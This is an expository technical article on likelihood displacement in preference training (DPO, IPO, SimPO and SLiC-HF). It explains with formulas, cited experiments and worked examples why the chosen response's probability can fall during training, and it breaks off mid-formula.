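# What preference training does to the probability of the responses it pushes down

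## What does preference training change in a language model?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to favour it over the other. A model that has learned to prefer response A to response B can still end up less likely to give A than it was before. The lost probability can even go to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. They call the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". Understanding how it can happen requires knowing what a model's probabilities are and what formula preference training minimises.

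### Responses as probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the prompt, and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes a vector known as the hidden embedding. It then multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

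$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because all tokens share the denominator, their probabilities add up to one. Raising one logit therefore lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits stay the same.

The model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

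$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of tokens before $y_k$. The model with parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, with $\pi$ for "policy", the usual term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions. A log-probability is never above zero, and closer to zero means more likely.

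Long responses have very low probabilities under any model. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the log-probability of the response is about −45 and its probability is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. The absolute value is therefore a poor measure of whether a model favors a response, and researchers mostly track how the log-probability changes during training. Those changes are easy to underrate on a logarithmic scale, where a fall of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times less likely.

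The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. If training lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, at least one other response must become more probable.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with unrelated text about an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

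Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model to raise the log-probability of example responses to prompts, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The data doesn't mark any response as bad, so other responses lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

Preference training adds that missing information through preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Pairs are useful partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Human raters compared the responses in early datasets. In most popular datasets today, according to Lambert, a strong language model rates responses generated by other models.

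The size of this stage has varied widely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for ChatGPT, Lambert counts roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 33,000 prompts with compared responses. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million of each, then added a short run of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This reinforcement learning stage has since become much larger, and by 2026 several developers were using it to train separate specialist models, which they then distilled into one. Preference training is now one stage among several, and a released model shows their combined effect. The cleanest evidence about preference training therefore comes from experiments that vary only that stage.

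### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied to GPT-3. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score $r(x, y)$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty is $\beta$ times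 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. Without it, the model could start producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

### The DPO loss

RLHF needs several networks in memory and a constant supply of fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both, direct preference optimization (DPO). They started from a known result about the RLHF objective: for any reward function, the best possible model is

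$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the best model and the reference model give a response, $r$ is the reward for that response, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^* / \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself:

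$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = (\ell_c - \ell_c^{\text{ref}}) - (\ell_r - \ell_r^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The terms $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives the chosen and rejected responses, and the superscript "ref" marks the same quantities under the reference model. The margin $m$ is how far the chosen response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model, minus how far the rejected response's has moved. The reference model is normally the model after SFT, so training begins with $m = 0$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the one from the RLHF penalty. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller margin is enough to lower the loss, so the model does not need to move as far from the reference.

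The opening puzzle is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the margin. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100, and $\beta = 0.1$. Training might move the chosen response to −95 and the rejected one to −105, which makes the margin 10 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Training might instead move them to −120 and −130. The margin and loss would be the same, although the chosen response would be nearly 500 million times less likely than at the start.

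Responses outside the preference pair do not appear in the DPO loss. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty covers every response the model could give. But Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that the same loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss therefore does not guarantee that the model stays near the reference model on all other responses.

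A model can have a good margin and still rank the two responses incorrectly. If the reference model strongly favoured the rejected response, the margin can grow a lot before the order flips. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that a model trained with DPO gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of its training pairs.

### What the gradient does

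Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In DPO, each step combines an upward push on the log-probability of the chosen response with a downward push on that of the rejected one. The downward push is called the negative gradient, and SFT has no equivalent.

Both pushes have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. In the example above, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10 and below 0.01 at a margin of 50. Training therefore acts mostly on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect only the weight, not the direction of either push.

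Preference training pushes up the probability of the chosen response, but that probability can still fall. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one act on the same parameters, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely can make the chosen one less likely too.

The weight also never reaches zero. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note that most datasets contain each pair only once, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss then has no finite minimum, and its ideal solution gives the rejected response a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is. In their toy experiments with three possible actions, DPO reduced the probability of an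 action that never won to zero at every $\beta$ they tried. These experiments used tables of three numbers, not language models, and real training runs stop long before any such limit, but the loss pushes in the same direction. They suggest that RLHF is less affected because, in practice, its reward model never fits the data closely enough to output infinite rewards.

### Other losses of the same kind

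DPO is one of many contrastive preference losses. To stop the margin from growing indefinitely, identity preference optimization (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, sets a fixed target for it and penalises the squared distance from that target. SLiC-HF (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses no reference model, stops widening the gap once the chosen response leads by a set amount, and adds an SFT term that keeps raising the probability of a target response. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, also drops the reference model, and it compares average log-probabilities per token so that long responses are not at a disadvantage.

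In the table, $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are again the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $n_c$ and $n_r$ are their lengths in tokens, and $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of SLiC-HF's target response. The developer sets $\tau$, $\delta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

| Method | Loss for one pair | When the contrastive push ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | Never entirely; it fades as $m$ grows |
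| IPO | $(m - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | At $m = \frac{1}{2\tau}$; beyond that it reverses |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - \ell_c + \ell_r) - \lambda\,\ell_t$ | Once $\ell_c - \ell_r$ reaches $\delta$ |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\frac{\ell_c}{n_c} - \beta\frac{\ell_r}{n_r} - \gamma)$ | Never entirely; it fades as the gap passes $\gamma$ |

Most of the differences between these losses have little bearing on the opening puzzle. Razin and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and the contrastive part of SLiC as one family, in which the loss for a pair depends only on $\ell_c - \ell_r$. Any such loss improves when the log-probabilities of both responses fall, provided that of the rejected response falls further. SimPO's division by length changes the relative weight of the two log-probabilities, but both can still fall. Only the SFT term in SLiC-HF, among the ingredients in the table, directly counteracts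 a fall, and it does so only for the response it targets.

### Where the responses come from

None of these formulas specifies where the two responses come from. Responses are on-policy if the current model has just sampled them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as a human writer, a different model or a fixed dataset. Lambert points out that people who work on preference training also call responses "on-policy" if they come from the checkpoint where training began, even though the model has changed since.

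In practice, preference pairs may come from the model being trained or from other models. For some experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. They did this once, before training, so the data was on-policy only in the loose sense. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B, a fairly large Alibaba model, and rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

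Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on the task of summarising Reddit posts, using an automatic ranker to judge the results. The model trained on pairs from other models (off-policy data) beat human-written summaries 83% of the time. Models trained on pairs sampled from their own starting model did so 82% to 86% of the time, depending on the ranking method and the target used for the SFT term. The off-policy runs were less stable. Their summaries kept getting longer as training went on, and the 83% came from picking a favourable checkpoint.

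The origin of the rejected response also affects what happens to probabilities. A model has some real tendency to give a response it has just sampled, so pushing that response down suppresses an existing behaviour. A rejected response from another model may have been very improbable from the start, but contrastive losses still change the model's parameters to make it even less likely.

Reinforcement learning methods sample new responses from the model during training and push some of them down. These methods include the RLHF procedure above and the newer group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) treats on-policy sampling and the negative gradient as separate ingredients. DPO on a fixed dataset uses the negative gradient without new samples.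 In rejection sampling, developers sample many responses from the model, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and apply ordinary SFT to them, so the method uses new samples without pushing any response down.

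## How much do the chosen and rejected responses lose?

In most published measurements of DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely during training, and the rejected one loses more. Sometimes the chosen response becomes more likely instead.

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training. It has occurred on a dataset $D$ if the preference loss has gone down and the chosen responses have nevertheless lost log-probability on average:

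$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \ell_c^{\text{after}} \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \ell_c^{\text{before}}$$

This effect has occurred for a single pair if the chosen response has a lower log-probability than it did before training. The average log-probability of chosen responses can fall even when many of them rise, so a dataset average doesn't show what happened to any one pair. The definition doesn't depend on the rejected response, although its log-probability usually falls too.

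Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. It is catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more likely. The size of a fall is a poor guide to its harm, because even a benign fall can be very large. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the responses that gained notably were "yes" and versions of the same word with a space in front.

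### Why the loss permits a fall

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, as the previous section showed, so it can approach zero while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −100, with $\beta = 0.1$, and training moves the chosen response to −120 and the rejected one to −160. The margin reaches 40 and the loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.018, even though the chosen response has again become nearly 500 million times less likely.

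*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. Developers therefore have to track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately to see whether the chosen response is becoming less likely.

Log-probabilities also have more room to fall than to rise, because they cannot go above zero but have no lower limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a related asymmetry. Raising the chosen response's probability by 50% adds $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ to the margin, whereas cutting the rejected response's probability by 50% adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. This helps explain why making the rejected response less likely is an easy way to reduce the loss, but not why the chosen response becomes less likely too, since DPO pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal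 weight.

### The measured falls

The first reports came in early 2024. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, credit the observation to Arka Pal and colleagues, who also proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent the fall. By February 2026, Pipano and colleagues listed eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

Many of these papers plot the implicit reward, $\beta(\ell - \ell^{\text{ref}})$, which is negative when a response is less likely than under the reference model. *From r to Q* trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for chosen responses stayed above zero.

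*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar and colleagues, appeared at about the same time and reported both outcomes. With Pythia-1.4B and the AlpacaFarm preference dataset, both the chosen and rejected responses lost log-probability throughout training. With the larger Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback dataset, the chosen responses gained log-probability and the rejected ones lost it. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback pairs are easier to separate because they often come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and that a larger model has more capacity to separate them. But the model and the dataset both differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which change mattered.

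In a toy problem, they varied only the number of prompts. Training with IPO on a few prompts made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, the chosen responses became less likely too. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, saw a similar difference in a language model after a single training step. A step on one pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and left unrelated responses almost unchanged, but a step on a whole batch of pairs made many of the chosen responses less likely.

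Ren and Sutherland (2025) give the most detailed curves on training data in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models, on 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the average log-probability of the chosen response, the rejected response and several variants that the models never saw in training.

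During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to −90 within eight passes through the data. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them widened. ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen responses fell faster than the originals. Ren and Sutherland attribute the difference to DPO's upward push, which applies directly only to the exact chosen wording. That push slowed the chosen responses' fall but did not reverse it. One sequence they tracked, the greedy response, became more likely. It consists of the model's most likely token at each position.

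Chosen and rejected responses can also lose probability on held-out data, which suggests that the drop is not just overfitting to the training pairs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this on test pairs in *DPO-Shift*. Before DPO, their Llama 3-8B model gave fairly high log-probabilities to most chosen and rejected responses. After DPO, far fewer responses were in that range, and the averages for both kinds had fallen. Their training data included UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Mistral-7B's chosen responses had gained, so the dataset alone does not determine whether chosen responses gain or lose probability. They also found UltraFeedback pairs whose responses barely differ, including one in which both are the single word "Female."

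The change in the chosen response's probability also depends on how long training runs. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on models that take images as well as text. The chosen response's implicit reward rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000. Stopping such a run early enough would leave the chosen responses more likely than at the start.

At the other extreme, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 HH-RLHF pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew by about 117, even though the chosen responses became about $10^{26}$ times less likely. Developers usually train for a few epochs at most, so these figures are better evidence of what the loss function does over very long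 training than of what happens in a typical released model.

Such numbers are hard to picture for long responses, but Razin and colleagues used responses of only one token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each on a different prompt.

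| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Before | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

These falls happened with one prompt and one-token answers, so displacement does not require a large dataset or long responses. The results do not contradict the single-pair result from Kim and colleagues, which covers one training step rather than the lowest point of a whole run. Several of the chosen tokens started with probabilities close to 1 and had almost no room to rise, but this does not fully explain the falls, because "No" in Gemma-2B started at 0.65 and still fell.

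### Is some fall to be expected?

*From r to Q* offers an argument that the chosen responses should fall when the reference model already matches them. It starts from an identity that holds for any trained model and any reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;\le\; 0$$

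The left side is the average change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference model. The right side is minus a KL divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Any training that changes the model's distribution therefore lowers the log-probability of the reference model's responses on average. The RLHF penalty uses the KL divergence in the other direction, averaging over the trained model's responses.

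For example, suppose a reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The first answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 and the second's falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 even though the probabilities still add up to one.

The argument so far covers the responses the reference model tends to produce, good or bad. Developers often train that model with SFT on the chosen responses in the preference dataset, as the original DPO paper recommends. If the model then reproduces the distribution of chosen responses exactly, averaging over them is the same as averaging over the model's own samples, so the argument applies to them too. In that case, the chosen responses must lose log-probability on average, by an amount equal to the KL divergence, because SFT has already given them the highest average log-probability that any model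 could and any change to the distribution lowers it.

The exact match is a strong assumption. Tajwar and colleagues point out that, in typical pipelines, the chosen and rejected responses both come from the reference model, so the chosen ones are not a representative sample of what it produces. Even SFT on the chosen responses alone may not reproduce their distribution. They add that the probability of chosen responses often falls when the assumption does not hold, so the drop must have other causes. Razin and colleagues also found drops in base models that had not been through the initial SFT.

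Some of the evidence fits the argument. In *From r to Q*, skipping SFT removed the fall, and Ren and Sutherland found that a longer SFT phase made the later fall more severe. Mistral-7B, whose chosen responses gained probability, had used different datasets for SFT and DPO. The argument is best taken as a reason to expect some fall after SFT on the same chosen responses, but not necessarily a large one, because the KL divergence could be small.

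### Optima that abandon the chosen response

A fall in the chosen response's probability is more worrying because, on a finite dataset, the DPO loss need not have a minimum at which that response is still reasonably likely. The previous section described Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that a response that always loses its comparisons ends up with a probability of zero. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the probabilities of chosen responses can also approach zero.

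Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model flexible enough to set the probability of each response independently. They prove that, for any positive $\beta$, the margin of every pair goes to infinity at the optimum. The model reaches the lowest possible loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. It could give each chosen response a probability of $10^{-100}$ and nearly all the rest to text that appears nowhere in the data. They say $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but doesn't change which solutions are optimal.

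The proof assumes that a model can set every probability independently, which real models cannot do. But Fisch and colleagues argue that this simplification is more realistic than it looks, because a typical dataset has only one or a few judgements per pair, while a model has billions of parameters. The proof shows which solutions minimise the loss, but not which one training will reach. A model that gives the chosen responses high probability and the rejected ones zero also minimises the loss.

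They analyse a very simple model, which ignores word order and gives each token a single score, to see where training might go. Suppose the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the shared words alone. As the score of "cat" rises, the model becomes less likely to produce "the" or "sat", and probability moves to "cat cat cat". The chosen response may gain at first, but the highest probability it could have falls with every step. No modern language model works this way, but the case shows that gradient descent can actually reach a degenerate solution.

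Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not determine the overall level of the probabilities, even when the best margins are finite. If a model minimises the loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor, say one millionth, leaves every ratio between them unchanged, so the new model minimises the loss too. The freed probability can go to any responses outside the data.

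IPO's fixed target for the margin solves the first problem but not the second, because IPO, like DPO, doesn't constrain the overall level. Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they replaced DPO with IPO in the one-token experiments.

Fisch and colleagues describe a side effect of the fixed target. If the data show that response C beats B and B beats A, IPO places C two target gaps above A. Adding the consistent judgement that C beats A should increase confidence in that order. But IPO also sets a target of one gap for this pair, and fitting all three pairs together reduces the distance between C and A to four thirds of a gap.

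### How often training corrects a wrong ranking

The margin can grow a lot before the model ranks a pair correctly. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models rank pairs correctly after preference training. Their ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. DPO training software usually reports a different accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin.

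Researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap in pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Repeating the experiment with GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B, using three random seeds for each model, gave the same main result. All the runs used one dataset.

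The reference model's starting gap explains much of this. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.313 to correct a gap of 10, to 0.127 for a gap of 20, and to 0.018 for a gap of 40. Gaps of this size are easy to find because a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens.

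DPO also gives wrongly ranked pairs no extra weight at the start of training, when every margin is zero. In GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato found that the 10% of pairs with the most cumulative weight accounted for about 11% of the total early on. That share reached 40% to 44% only after 1,000 epochs.

Models released by other developers did no better. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% for four open models trained on preferences, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability, but adjusting for length raised the accuracies to only 53% to 54%. Perfect optimisation on perfect preference data would have brought most of these models above 95% at typical settings of $\beta$.

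Even perfect optimisation would not make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one in every pair. RLHF and DPO both start from the reference model's preferences, and the reward shifts those preferences by a limited amount. If $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward between the two responses, the ideal RLHF model changes the gap between their log-probabilities by $\Delta r/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta r = 1$, that is 10 units. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 units, the ideal model still favours it by 10.

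Building on this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model never favours a rejected response over the chosen one by $\Delta r/\beta$ or more. They add that DPO's push weakens before the chosen response becomes the more likely one. In the example above, the push has dropped to about a quarter of its initial strength by the time the two responses are equally likely.

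Their claim about equivalence is stronger than the mathematics requires. Kim and colleagues show that the ideal RLHF model also minimises the DPO loss when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, without any such condition on the reference model. The condition instead identifies the pairs that the ideal result of either method would leave in the wrong order. This gives developers a reason to check how the reference model ranks the pairs before training begins.

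Ranking accuracy does not measure how good a model's answers are, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also measured win rate, the share of prompts for which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer to a baseline. Early in DPO training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling.

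## Why does pushing one response down lower the other?

A DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down by changing the same parameters. Two responses to the same prompt usually depend on those parameters in similar ways, so pushing the rejected response down tends to lower the chosen one too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this coupling gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The chosen response loses probability when the downward push lowers it more than the upward push raises it.

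### Gradient entanglement

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Each is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises that response's log-probability fastest. A DPO step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

If the step is small, the change in a response's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. An inner product, written $\langle a, b\rangle$, multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results, and $\|a\|^2 = \langle a, a\rangle$ is a vector's squared length. Therefore

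$$\Delta \ell_c \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \ell_r \approx C\left(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The chosen response becomes less likely when the inner product of $g_c$ and $g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$, and the rejected response becomes more likely when it is larger than $\|g_r\|^2$. The margin grows in both cases because it changes by $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative.

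Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (2, 1)$. The inner product is 2, and the squared lengths are 1 and 5. With $C = 1$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected one by $2 - 5 = -3$. Both responses become less likely, and the margin still grows by 2. If we swap the two gradients, the chosen log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected one by 1, so the margin again grows by 2.

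| Inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed both of their squared lengths, so the chosen response can fall only if its gradient is the shorter one. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice. SFT may contribute to this. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely, so a response the model already fits well tends to have a short gradient. That would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that a longer SFT phase made the later fall worse.

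Other losses can weight the two pushes differently. If the weights are $d_c$ for the chosen response and $d_r$ for the rejected one, the chosen response rises as long as the inner product is below $(d_c/d_r)\,\|g_c\|^2$. Adding an SFT term increases $d_c$, which makes a rise more likely. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts with ten different losses, and the results mostly followed this pattern. DPO lowered both log-probabilities, while the four losses with an extra term for the chosen response consistently raised its log-probability.

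Real training averages over many pairs. At the first step, when all pairs have equal weight, the formula for the DPO gradient in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,(F^+ - F^-)$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ are the average gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. What happens to any one chosen response then depends on how its gradient lines up with both averages, including the contributions of rejected responses to other prompts.

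### Shared words

To find out which parts of a response cause the coupling, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct label was the chosen response and the opposite label was the rejected one. They varied only the wording around the label:

- "Positive." against "Negative."
- "Positive sentiment." against "Negative sentiment."
- "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." against the same sentence with "Negative".

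The chosen response became more likely only in the one-word version. Its probability fell in the other two, and fell further in the one with the longer shared ending. In a fourth version, with shared words on both sides of the label, the token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the same word in both responses were much more similar, in some cases almost identical.

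The shared words after the label matter because the model predicts them with different confidence in the two responses. Suppose it gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative". Training pushes that token's logit up with strength $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ in the chosen response and down with strength $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$ in the rejected one. If the two contexts share most of their parameters, the logit falls in both. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for two responses that differ in one word, assuming that the model predicts the later shared words more confidently in the chosen response. To first order, the words before the difference keep the same probability in the chosen response, the differing word becomes more likely, and every later word becomes less likely. If enough words follow the difference, the chosen response becomes less likely overall.

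In the two versions of the experiment with shared endings, the formula wrongly predicted that the probability of the chosen response would rise. It fell, even though the measured inner products did not exceed $\|g_c\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The formula also describes plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas developers generally use batches and optimisers that rescale each parameter's update. It explains how the two responses are coupled, but it does not reliably predict whether the chosen response will become more or less likely in a given run.

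### What embeddings add

Inner products between gradients with billions of entries are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues express the coupling in terms of the vectors a model uses to represent text. They write $h$ for the hidden embedding and $w_z$ for the unembedding of token $z$, which is the token's row in the final matrix. The token's logit is then $\langle w_z, h\rangle$.

Their analysis treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change directly, along with the final matrix. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out the architecture of a real model, where one set of network weights produces all the hidden embeddings and training cannot change one of them independently. The analysis also covers only infinitely small steps, so the theorems describe the direction of change at a given moment, not the outcome of a whole run.

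For a single pair of one-token responses, their result amounts to

$$\frac{d\ell_c}{dt} \;\propto\; (1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \langle w_c - \bar{w},\; w_c - w_r\rangle$$

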